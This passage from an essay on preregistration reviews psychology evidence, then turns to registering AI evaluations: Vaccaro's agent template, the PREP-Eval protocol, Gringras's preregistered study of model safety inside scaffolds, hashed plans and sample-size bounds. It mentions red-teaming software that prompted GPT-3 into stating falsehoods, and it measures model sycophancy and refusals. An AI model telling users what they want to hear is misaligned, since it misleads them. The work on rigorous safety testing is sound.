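Authors may also choose the format because they expect a null result and want a guarantee of publication, or because their hypothesis is a long shot. Nobody assigned the papers to a format at random, so the comparison cannot exclude this, and it may well account for part of the 44%. It does not account for the 96%. Suppose a share *t* of the hypotheses that psychologists test is true. A study detects a true effect with probability *p*, its statistical power, and wrongly reports a false one 5% of the time. Honest reporting of single tests would then give a success rate of

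*t* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

Psychologists conventionally aim for 80% power. At that level the success rate cannot exceed 80%, even if every hypothesis is true. A rate of 96% would require at least 96% power and hypotheses that are almost always true. A rate of 44% is unremarkable, since studies with 90% power would produce it if 46% of their hypotheses were true. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as support, which makes 96% somewhat easier to reach, but the 36 successes in 100 replications also suggest that the success rate in the ordinary literature is far too high.

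Registered reports might lower the success rate by stopping researchers from reshaping disappointing results, or by publishing null results that other journals would have refused. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations, and Scheel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the format reduces bias.

A later study, O’Mahony’s *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), used closer matching. It paired each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. O’Mahony also checked 12 papers of each type for hypotheses invented after the results were known, and found signs of them only in the ordinary papers. That sample is tiny, and she asks for a replication. Another worry is that researchers reserve the format for dull, safe questions.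 The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* describes a comparison in which the two kinds of paper differed only slightly in the novelty of their questions. The Center promotes registered reports, but its research director, Tim Errington, stresses that this study was not randomised either.

### Evidence from parapsychology

Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, is an unusually good test case because if such abilities do not exist, every hypothesis in the field is false and a sound test should give a positive result about 5% of the time.

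The field also has a registry that reviews submissions. Since 2012, the Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has asked researchers for detailed plans, returned almost all of the plans for revision, and then posted them on a public site from which researchers cannot withdraw them. Registration does not guarantee publication. Wiseman and Watt compared studies from this registry with unregistered ones in the same journals and found that results supported 16 of 100 registered hypotheses and 95 of 204 unregistered ones. Studies under an older scheme at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which reviewed plans in advance between 1976 and 1992, showed a similar gap.

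| Registration | Comparison by | Hypotheses supported: registered | Hypotheses supported: unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered reports, psychology | Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% |
| Plans reviewed by a journal, parapsychology | Earlier study cited by Wiseman and Watt | 8% | 28% |
| Plans reviewed by a registry, parapsychology | Wiseman and Watt | 16% | 47% |
| Filed plans, psychology | Tilburg University group | about 68% | about 68% |

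Watt helped to found the Edinburgh registry, and the two authors did all the coding. They note that the registered studies may also have been better in other ways. Even so, 16% is about three times the rate expected by chance if the field has no real effects. Wiseman and Watt mention possible flaws that no plan would remove, such as participants picking up clues through their ordinary senses. Thirteen of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had either not returned results or been discontinued, so missing failures may also have raised the figure.

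The last row of the table is the important one for anyone who proposes simply filing plans for AI agents. It comes from *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, which van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues presented at a 2025 congress on peer review. They matched 193 preregistered studies to 193 that were not preregistered, and found no association between preregistration and either significant results or effect size. They concluded that preregistration did not appear to prevent researchers from adjusting their analyses until a result became significant.

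That conclusion is a little too strong. The preregistered studies had much larger samples, averaging 960 against 537, and larger samples detect more true effects. The success rates could therefore be equal even if false positives had dropped. The margin of error was also wide. Still, if preregistration had an effect similar to the one Scheel and colleagues found for registered reports, this comparison would probably have shown it.

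Van den Akker's group did not find in its comparison that preregistered studies report smaller effects or more null results. In her argument for preregistering experiments on AI agents, Vaccaro nevertheless cites the group, alongside Scheel's, as early evidence of both patterns.

### How closely researchers follow filed plans

Filed plans may achieve so little partly because researchers often depart from them without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles came with 38 plans. Eleven were unusable, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because they lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis.

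Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plan in every respect, one disclosed all its deviations, and 24 had at least one deviation that they did not fully disclose, including nine that disclosed none of theirs. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies), both of which can change a result.

Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the authors and changed 14 of 162 after hearing back. Some authors had followed suggestions from reviewers. Others thought certain details too obvious to mention, such as removing duplicate responses from the same internet address. Claesen and colleagues treated all deviations as equal and say they found no proof of misconduct. They also disclose that they had not preregistered their own study.

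Disclosing a deviation from a preregistered plan can be quick. One team planned to test 80 children but tested 81, and explained in a sentence that it had recruited one by mistake. Another excluded four participants for a reason not in its plan, said so, and added that including them would not have changed the results.

The count of 24 out of 27 may be too low, because the raters gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague. A team that registers "a regression with possible predictors" can hardly deviate from its plan. Claesen and colleagues cite a study of gambling research by Heirene and colleagues, whose raters could not determine adherence for about 41% of the items they scored because the plan, or both the plan and the paper, lacked detail.

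Those were early days for the practice, and Claesen and colleagues expected it to improve. Larger and later studies give mixed support for that hope:

- *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared the hypotheses in 459 plans with those in the published articles. In 52% of the studies, the article left out at least one registered hypothesis, and in 57% it added one. In 18% the direction of a prediction had changed.
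- van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, checked 300 studies and found frequent undisclosed deviations, with no sign of improvement over time. Heirene's smaller gambling study did find improvement between 2017 and 2020.
- *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* looked at 100 preregistered reviews that pool earlier studies, published in 2021. All 100 deviated from their plans. The median was nine deviations, and the median number undisclosed was eight.
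- *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found four papers, 28% of its sample, that either kept to the plan or disclosed every deviation.

The Tilburg researchers also found that plans often contained poor descriptions of hypotheses, statistical models and inference criteria, according to a summary of van den Akker's doctoral thesis published by IOPS, a Dutch graduate school. An inference criterion is the rule for deciding whether a result supports the hypothesis, so it serves the same purpose as a success threshold for an AI agent. Detailed templates led to more usable plans. The summary suggests that registered reports may be the more promising practice.

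Registered reports have problems of their own. Clayson, Carbine and colleagues examined both preregistered studies and registered reports in *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* newsletter, they found 385 registered studies, of which 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those 92 fully kept to their plans. The newsletter does not separate the two kinds of study, so we can't tell from its figures whether registered reports did better. Many of the other 293 studies may still be under way, but some presumably have results that were never published, as happens in medicine. Claesen and colleagues also cite a 2018 review that found some journals had accepted plans in principle without making them available, so readers could not compare the articles with the plans.

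Nobody in this literature has shown that most deviations are self-serving. Clayson blames lack of time and a belief that small changes do not matter. Fear also plays a part. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists, found that about 45% of those who had never preregistered a study worried that deviating from a plan would make their work less credible. About 17% of those who had preregistered said this had happened to them. If readers punish authors who admit to changes, other authors will learn not to disclose theirs. A company has more to lose by disclosing a changed safety threshold than a psychologist does by disclosing a deviation.

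### A retracted paper about rigour

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published what looked like strong evidence for preregistration, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues. Four laboratories each contributed four new findings, and all four laboratories then tried to replicate each of the 16, usually with about 1,500 participants. About 86% of the replications succeeded, and the effects were on average 97% as large as in the original confirmatory tests. The paper attributed these results to preregistration, large samples and open methods. Its authors included Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, one of the three psychologists who wrote *False-Positive Psychology*.

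The paper stated that the researchers had preregistered all the analyses, for the individual studies and for the project as a whole. But Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer read the project's records and found that it had set out mainly to study whether effects shrink as people keep repeating an experiment. The researchers had not registered the replication rate in the paper's title as the main outcome. Bak-Coleman and Devezer also pointed out that every laboratory in the project had used the recommended practices, so the project could not show that those practices caused the high rate.

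The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice listed the false statements about preregistration, misstated hypotheses, incomplete reporting, and measures and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data. The authors had preregistered the individual experiments and replications, but they agreed to the retraction because their statement about preregistering the whole project was wrong. They called this an honest mistake and rejected the journal's other criticisms. The journal invited them to submit a new manuscript.

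The retraction shows that a claim of preregistration means little until someone reads the plan, though it does not show that the 16 findings were false. These authors knew more about the subject than almost anyone, and the journal's reviewers still accepted their statement. The retraction was possible because the records were public, two outsiders read them, and an editor was willing to act. The COMPare team had read the plans of medical trials just as carefully but seldom got a correction.

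### Whether a prediction made in advance is better evidence

Some critics think the emphasis on timing is a mistake. Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the drift. Physicists count this as strong evidence for the theory, although the observation came first. These critics would judge a theory by how well it fits the facts, regardless of when somebody wrote down a prediction.

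Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues apply a version of this argument to psychology in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They hold that the field's real weakness is vague theory. A good theory determines what to predict and how to test it, so a registered plan adds little. If a theory is vague enough to fit many predictions, registering one of them does not improve it. They also worry that people will treat registration itself as a mark of quality.

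Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that readers do not need to know what a researcher had in mind beforehand. They can judge the hypothesis by its rationale. They can judge the result if the researcher publishes the data and materials and shows how the result changes under other reasonable analyses. If it holds under all of them, it hardly matters which analysis the researcher thought of first.

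In *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, Lakens (2019) grants that a plan's date adds no evidence by itself. He defends preregistration with the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. A claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. To judge a test's severity, readers need to know what else the researcher would have accepted as a success. Two articles may report the same measure, data and result, but if one author would have reported any of ten measures, that author's test was much easier to pass. Lakens argues that preregistration is meant to show readers this difference, which they cannot see from the articles alone.

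This is also why deviating from a preregistered plan doesn't necessarily invalidate a study. A researcher who finds that the planned analysis rests on a false assumption should change the analysis, and may reach a more valid conclusion from a less severe test. Readers can weigh the gain in validity against the loss of severity only if the paper reports the change.

Lakens's answer seems right, but Rubin's alternative would also work where researchers publish everything. That rarely happens in AI deployments. The refund shop will not release 6,000 customer records for strangers to try other analyses, so its dated plan is more valuable. The objection about weak theory matters less here because the shop has no theory of refunds to test. It wants to know whether to keep the agent, and its plan is partly a promise about what it will do. Szollosi and colleagues are still right that registering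 a poor criterion does not improve it.

### Review before results for a deployment

Filing a plan would put the refund shop in roughly the same position as the *Psychological Science* authors. Its outside accountants have a copy and will check the result, but nobody asked them to judge the plan itself. For something closer to a registered report, the shop would have to let a reviewer block the launch until the plan is acceptable. The reviewer could be the accountants, an insurer or the shop's payment processor, as long as the manager who wants the agent cannot overrule them.

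Such a reviewer could have made the shop clarify its 25% threshold, show the results of any private pilot and count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments.

The other half of a registered report, the promise to publish whatever the result, is harder to transfer to agent deployments. A journal can easily agree to publish a null result, but nobody can sensibly promise to keep an agent that pays out money by mistake. The parties can still settle the arrangements around that decision beforehand. The reviewer can agree to publish the result, good or bad, for the same fee. The shop can agree to judge the manager on how well the trial was run, so that the agent's failure doesn't ruin the manager's career. The people who must switch the agent off can receive their instructions before launch, so they can act without another meeting.

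Reviewing preregistered plans takes time. The Edinburgh registry received 98 plans in 13 years, and its administrators asked for changes to nearly every one. A company that gets a new model version every few weeks would need much faster review.

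## Registering the plan of an AI evaluation before it is run

An AI evaluation tests what a model or agent can do, how often it fails, or how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and deployers consult them before they buy. Whoever runs the test usually also chooses the benchmark, settings and scoring method, and can quickly rerun it if the score is disappointing.

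Researchers have worked out in detail how to register AI evaluations, and one large safety study followed a registered plan, with some changes. There is little public evidence that developers register their own evaluations. The main protocol also has a gap that matters for deployments, because evaluators register how they will measure a system but decide afterwards what to do about the result.

### Why AI tests leave more room for selection

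Vaccaro compares types of research by how much it costs to run a study again and how many defensible ways there are to run it. Experiments on people leave researchers many choices, but each new version requires recruiting and paying more participants. Ordinary benchmark tests are cheap to repeat, but their fixed questions and standard scoring leave fewer choices. Experiments on the behaviour of AI agents are cheap to repeat and leave researchers many choices.

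The choices in an AI evaluation include the model and its version, the wording of the prompt (the text given to the model), the temperature (a setting that controls randomness), the tools the agent may use, the number of retries, and what to do when the agent refuses to answer. Twelve prompts, three models, four temperatures and three ways of handling refusals make 432 possible experiments, and a typical paper reports one of them.

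The 2,430 versions of Vaccaro's anchoring test came from just six such choices: nine models, three general instructions, three anchor distances (how extreme the arbitrary number was), three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for outliers. For each version she calculated an index that is zero if the number has no effect and positive if it pulls the estimate towards itself. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, but the models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three of the nine models, each from a different family, and truthfully report that all three show human-like anchoring. Readers who didn't know how the three were picked would take this for a robustness check.

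Vaccaro presents this as an illustration, and it has limits as evidence. Some of the spread presumably reflects real differences between models and questions. The extremes also show what a determined researcher could report, which is worse than what an honest one would probably report by accident. But the determined researcher is the relevant case when a company has a product to sell.

Vaccaro quotes economists who draw the opposite conclusion from the low cost. Horton and colleagues argue that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Someone could then try 100 versions for $100 in under an hour. Vaccaro replies that this makes registration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages people from searching for a good result. She points out that medical researchers register reviews of existing studies, although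 reanalysing those studies costs almost nothing. That precedent is less encouraging than she suggests, since the preregistered psychology meta-analyses described earlier all departed from their plans.

Machine learning researchers often publish their code instead of registering a plan, so that others can rerun the experiment. This lets outsiders confirm that the published version gives the reported number, but it doesn't reveal the versions that the researchers tried and dropped. Reviewers could search for those, but few have the time or would want to pay for it.

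### A template for experiments on agents

Vaccaro proposes a registration form that requires researchers to fix these choices in advance. They give the exact model version, the settings, the limits on length and retries, and the full text of the prompt, because small changes in its wording can alter a model's behaviour. They name the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, which can include a minimum effect size. If another AI model will grade the answers, they register that model's version and instructions too.

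The form also includes a pilot history, in which the researchers state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is often reasonable, but the researchers may have chosen that prompt because it produced the answer they expected.

Researchers who want to show that a result holds across models must list all the models in advance and report on each. They can still adapt the study if they register the rule for adapting it. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers will supply more context if the agent gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right and switch to harder questions if it gets more than 90% right. Finally, they confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Nobody can verify this from the form alone, but a false confirmation would embarrass the researchers more than having said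 nothing.

The refund shop's registration would not meet this form's requirements in at least two places. It records the agent's final instructions but not how many earlier versions the shop tried. It also has no rule for requests on which the agent crashes or runs out of time. If that happens in 300 of the 6,000 cases and staff have to finish them, the shop could decide afterwards whether to count the staff's time against the agent.

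### PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the main protocol for registering evaluations. It is intended mostly for small and medium-sized teams that adapt existing models to new uses, such as the refund shop. Two of the ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office but write in a personal capacity. The protocol borrows its layout from CRISP-DM, a widely used 1990s procedure for data-mining projects, and adds two registration steps.

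| Phase | What the evaluators do | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose of the evaluation, the system under test and the criteria for success; list resources and risks | They draft it |
| 2. Evaluation design | Choose and justify the methods, such as benchmarks, human ratings or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail); specify the analysis | They draft it |
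| 3. Project plan | Write the full plan (step 3.1) | They register it (step 3.2) |
| 4. Data collection | Run any pilots, then the full test | They may change it after the pilots, and record the changes |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis, check its assumptions | They may change it after seeing the data, and record the changes |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions, decide what to do next (step 6.3) | They file a final report that explains every deviation (step 6.4) |

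PREP-Eval deliberately allows any deviation that evaluators explain clearly, and Carro and colleagues expect teams to go back and revise earlier steps. This flexibility may persuade more teams to try it, but it makes readers rely heavily on the final report to learn what changed. In phase 5, for example, evaluators may decide which data to exclude after they have started looking at it. Exclusion rules were among the things psychologists most often changed without saying so.

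PREP-Eval places pilots after registration, so a reader can see how they changed the plan. However, another weakness is that its checklist omits tests the team ran before registering, which Vaccaro's form covers. An evaluator could report both kinds of trial by describing those run before registration at step 3.2 and later ones at step 6.4.

The evaluators write the deviation report themselves. Psychologists rarely disclosed all their deviations, so self-reporting is unlikely to be enough. Carro and colleagues leave open who would receive and manage the registrations, and do not assign anyone to compare the two documents.

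#### The decision at step 6.3

Phase 1 of PREP-Eval includes setting success criteria, mostly for the evaluation itself, such as how narrow a confidence interval must be for the result to count as reliable. In one worked example comparing two face recognition systems, the evaluation succeeds if it establishes whether the new system is better, worse or no different. This is a fair standard for a measurement because the evaluators have no reason to prefer one answer.

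A deployer also needs to know what score is good enough. Carro and colleagues leave this out on purpose because it depends on the use. A 1% error rate may be acceptable when software sorts pictures and catastrophic when it drives a car. Evaluators therefore consider deployment at step 6.3, when they already know the score. A shop could follow the protocol honestly, measure a 9% saving in staff time, and then decide that 9% was enough. A team deploying an agent should therefore add its success and safety thresholds to the plan at step 3.2, which the protocol does not prevent.

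#### Worked examples

Five of the six worked examples in *PREP-Eval* apply the protocol to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples therefore show that the protocol can describe an evaluation, but not that using it changes what evaluators report. One example covers an AI customer service agent, but it stops at the registered plan.

In another example, Carro and colleagues reconstruct a plan for a 2023 study by Casper and colleagues, who trained software to write prompts that would make GPT-3 state falsehoods. Casper's team had not publicly registered a plan. Carro and colleagues give a target of more than 70% false statements, up from about 30% with ordinary prompts, and report that the team met it with 74%. They wrote the reconstruction after the study's result was published, which is fine for an illustration, but registration is meant to prevent people from writing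 the plan after the result is known.

They also note that the study gave no measure of uncertainty for the 74%, which came from 100 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for 74 out of 100 is about 65% to 82%, so the 70% target has the same ambiguity as the refund shop's 25%.

#### Public or private

Teams can make the registration at step 3.2 public, or show it only to a review board or another trusted party. Some plans should stay private for a time. A plan to test whether a model helps people build weapons could reveal dangerous information, and a company may not want competitors to learn about an unreleased product.

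Public registration can help prevent a team from running its test in secret, writing a plan that fits the result, and registering the plan as if the test were still to come. If outsiders can comment on the plan, they may ask for a change, and the team's secret data will no longer match the plan. Carro and colleagues think even a small required change can prevent this kind of fraud. Private registration could offer the same protection only if a reviewer read the plan and had the power to insist on changes.

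The protocol also lets teams register the plan in a version control system, which tracks changes to files. This is a weak safeguard if the team controls the system, because the team may be able to alter the history.

### A preregistered safety study

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a registered study of whether models behave as safely inside agents as they do in ordinary tests. A scaffold is software that surrounds a model and splits up tasks, passes messages and calls tools. Developers usually report safety benchmarks for the model alone, but an agent's users get the model and scaffold together.

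The study tested six models on 2,617 items in four arrangements. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, called ReAct, it could reason in steps and use simple tools. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the answer before the first copy revised it. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each separately and combined the answers. The items came from four benchmarks, which test whether a model shows social bias, repeats common misconceptions, tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy), and refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

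The bare models gave the safe answer 75.9% of the time, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. Gringras had registered that a difference within two percentage points either way would count as negligible. The differences for ReAct and the critic fell within that margin, although both were statistically significant. Without the registered margin, an author could have claimed either that scaffolds significantly reduce safety or that they make no real difference.

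Gringras also registered a prediction for each of the four benchmarks. The results confirmed one, that the critic would reduce sycophancy. Gringras had also predicted that scaffolds would make models choose "unknown" more often when the text did not contain the answer to a question about social groups. The critic had this effect but ReAct did not, so Gringras counted the prediction as unconfirmed. Without the registration, it would have been easy to rewrite the prediction afterwards as one about critics.

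#### How the scoring changed the findings

For the benchmark on refusals, software has to decide whether a written answer is a refusal. The registered plan gave this job to an AI judge, the model Gemini 3 Flash. An earlier version of the paper instead used a program that looked for typical phrases of refusal, which Gringras now describes as a departure from the plan. The program could mistake an agent's lengthy reasoning for partial compliance with a dangerous request. The current version returns to the registered judge and shows what difference this made to five exploratory findings, four of which have simple figures:

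| Exploratory finding | Phrase-matching program | Registered AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals of harmless requests under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in a measure of exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| "Boundary softening" in the model DeepSeek V3.2 | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Rate of information leakage in the agent's internal calls | 39.3% | 4.4% |

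Only the first of the five findings stayed much the same. Gringras concludes that the phrase-matching program would have created, reversed or overstated the other four. A researcher who chose the scoring method after seeing both sets of results could therefore have reported very different findings depending on that choice.

The main result is more reliable because software scored about 81% of the answers by reading off a multiple-choice option, without a judge. Map-reduce also reduced measured safety in all 18 versions of the main analysis, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers.

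Registering the judge did not ensure that its scores were accurate. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the registered judge on about 95% of the answers compared. But when GPT-5.2 rescored a small sample from the refusal benchmark, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Gringras acknowledges that a blinded check by people would be stronger.

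Question format also matters. In a smaller experiment, which Gringras designed in advance but labels exploratory, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice form and in their own words. On 70 questions about sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the independent answer 42% of the time in multiple-choice form and 75% of the time in its own words. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so the model's behaviour may not account for the whole gap. Even so, a developer that registered "at least 60%" without naming the format could pass or fail depending on which format it chose.

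Part of the map-reduce result has a similar cause. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, the answer options usually got lost, and the separate parts of the agent worked without them. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the drop in scores for four models, and none of it for Llama 4. The registered comparison established that scores fell, but it could not show on its own that the models had become less safe.

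#### Departures from the plan

The paper lists nine differences from the registered plan. It marks four as resolved, including the scoring method, because the current version follows the plan on those points. The other five remain. Gringras added a sixth model, replaced the main statistical model, limited the main analysis to short prompts and tried far fewer alternative analyses than planned. A configuration error also halved the maximum length of answers from the scaffolded models.

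The most instructive change, described elsewhere in the paper, shows that a test can be registered precisely, on time and in public and still be the wrong test. The questions registered to test sycophancy turned out to ask about facts, such as whether the model uses a particular technical component. Gringras noticed this after the questions had already been used in early data collection, registered an addendum with suitable ones and kept the old ones as a comparison.

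A separate registration for a follow-up experiment specified new questions and particular statistical tests. Gringras reused questions from the main study and did not run those tests, so he presents the results as descriptive. This is a good way to handle a departure from the plan, because readers get the data without mistaking it for a confirmed prediction.

Differences between models may matter more to deployers than the averages. Under the map-reduce scaffold, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11% to 30% for Llama 4, while the average across all tested models barely changed. A registration that names only the model omits the scaffold, which can change the result by almost 20 points in either direction.

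### What a hash and a timestamp can prove

A company that wants to keep its plan private can still prove later what the plan said. It adds a line of random characters to the file and then computes the file's hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

The company then sends the string to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the date. The service never sees the plan. After the test, the company publishes the file, and anyone can hash it again and compare the result with the signed string. The random characters stop competitors from guessing the plan. Without them, if the only secret were a whole-number threshold between 1% and 100%, competitors could hash all hundred possible plans and see which one matched.

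A dated signature on the plan proves that the file existed on that date. It does not show when the test took place, so a company could finish its test in May, write the plan to fit the results, have it signed on 1 June and claim to have started on 2 June. To prove that the criterion came first, the company needs separate evidence that the results did not yet exist. This evidence is easier to provide for a deployment trial on next month's refund requests, which customers haven't made yet, than for a benchmark, which anyone with the questions can run in private.

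A hash also cannot show that the company made only one plan. The shop could have five files signed, with success thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. If staff time then falls by 9%, it can publish the 5% file, which has a genuine signature, and delete the others. A company can also repeat a registered test until it passes and report only the last attempt. A registry can prevent the first trick by listing every plan, including sealed ones, under its owner's name. Preventing the second requires someone to keep a log of every run, in a form the company cannot edit.

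The proof also doesn't cover the system that the company tested. Developers who release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can hash those too, but a deployer that uses a model over the internet usually has only its name to identify it. Gringras had to exclude 2,000 answers recorded as coming from Gemini 3 Pro because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. Checking the records revealed the error, which a hash of the plan could not have done. Even if the company tests the right model, it may later deploy it with different instructions or tools.

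A hash cannot show whether the threshold was sensible, which is a matter of judgment. For example, a signed promise to keep wrongful payments below 50% is as easy to verify as one to keep them below 0.1%.

### How many evaluations have a registered plan

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) provide supporting evidence in *Evaluation Cards*. They built a public database that combines about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Each benchmark's record has a field for a link to a preregistration, which was filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks.

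Some of the evaluations may still have had a plan. Software fills in most of the database from existing sources, and none of the three main sources that Reuel and colleagues describe is a registry of plans. They deliberately left commitments made before a test to outside registries. Another field, which records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, also stood at 0.0%, although plenty of benchmarks are still in use. The preregistration field is also attached to the benchmark, whereas a plan normally belongs to one use of it, so a study like Gringras's could be registered without being recorded in that field.

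More than 96% of the results in the database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders reported about 17% of these settings on average, and the developers reported none. For 98% of all pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers seldom have a second score for comparison. Developers who leave out the settings may still have written a plan before the test, but outsiders could not check the test against it.

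*PRML* found few decision rules in Singapore's case studies, but it counted only those the participants published, and some participants may have kept their thresholds private. A second reader could check the count by going through the same documents with a written definition of a decision rule.

Carro and colleagues found similar gaps in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The cards they examined, from some of the largest developers, gave very little information about why the developer had chosen the reported benchmarks or whether it had run others that it didn't report. Leaving out benchmark results is like omitting planned outcomes from a medical article, except that there is no registry entry to reveal the omission.

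Some AI evaluations are preregistered privately. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, stated in 2024 that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. Working from an agreed plan may well save time, but if the plans stay private, outsiders cannot tell how closely the institute follows them.

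Official guidance could make registration more common. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued AI 800-2, a draft on AI evaluation. Gringras points out that the draft does not require developers to test safety in more than one question format or inside scaffolds. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month, goes further on planning by calling for preregistered audits. Auditors who adopt that advice should also register the format, the scaffold and the scoring method, since Gringras found that each can change the result.

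## How much testing a stated safety margin needs

A harm ceiling is a claim about every case an agent will handle, but a trial covers only some of them. When the refund shop registers a ceiling of 1 wrongful payment in 1,000, it has to show that the true rate is lower, and it can calculate before launch how many cases that will take. A deployer that skips this calculation may register a limit that its trial could never confirm.

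### The rule of three

Suppose the agent handles *n* requests without a single wrongful payment. If every request has the same chance *p* of going wrong, and one failure does not make another more likely, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent that wrongly pays 1 request in 1,000 would still get through 1,000 cases without a failure about 37% of the time, so 1,000 clean cases prove little. To find the highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, the shop sets this expression equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, which gives

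*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded their fellow surgeons of it when some were claiming operations with no deaths or even no complications. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, works through the refund shop's exact figure. To get an upper bound of 0.001, one needs to run 3,000 trials and "hope for the best, namely 0 events".

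A single failure changes the sum considerably. According to the table in *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, the 3 becomes 4.74 after one failure, 6.30 after two and 9.15 after four. One wrongful payment in 3,000 cases therefore raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000. The shop can use the same numbers to plan its trial:

| Wrongful payments | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 (the ceiling) | Below 0.8 in 1,000 (the registered margin) | Below 0.5 in 1,000 (a margin of a factor of two) |
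|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 5,925 | 9,480 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 7,875 | 12,600 |
| 4 | 9,150 | about 11,440 | 18,300 |

The registered margin therefore allows only one mistake in the shop's 6,000 cases, and a twofold margin would have allowed none.

Strict margins also reject good agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.4 in 1,000, half of what the registered margin allows, would fail about 69% of the time by making more than one wrongful payment in 6,000 cases. To give that agent an 80% chance of passing, the shop would have to run about 24,000 cases, or four months, and allow up to 12 wrongful payments. The shop can reasonably choose the longer trial, but it has to do so before launch. Registration should prevent later changes, such as changing the trial to two months because the agent has settled in.

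The upper bound is a poor estimate of the actual error rate. After 3,000 clean cases, a manager who budgets for 1 wrongful payment in 1,000 will probably budget for too many. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends combining the count with whatever else is known, which for the shop might include its staff's own error rate. This is good advice for budgeting, but for a pass mark it again raises the question of who chooses the prior information, so the shop would have to register that too.

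### Kaur's limit on what a clean test can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities:

1. The harm rate is either *p*, which is too high, or *r* × *p*, which is acceptable. Here *r* is a number between 0 and 1, so *r* = 0.5 means that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.
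2. A tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no harm. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n* if the rate is too high and (1 − *rp*)^*n* if it is acceptable.
3. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the factor by which the odds of the bad possibility shrink. For small *p* it is roughly *e*^(−*np*(1 − *r*)).
4. The tester decides in advance how far the odds must shrink. Kaur calls this factor τ (tau), so τ = 0.1 means that the odds must fall to a tenth of what they were.

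Solving for *n* gives the condition

*n* ≥ −ln τ / (*p*(1 − *r*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, *r* at 0.5 and τ at 0.1, the tester needs about 4,600 clean trials.

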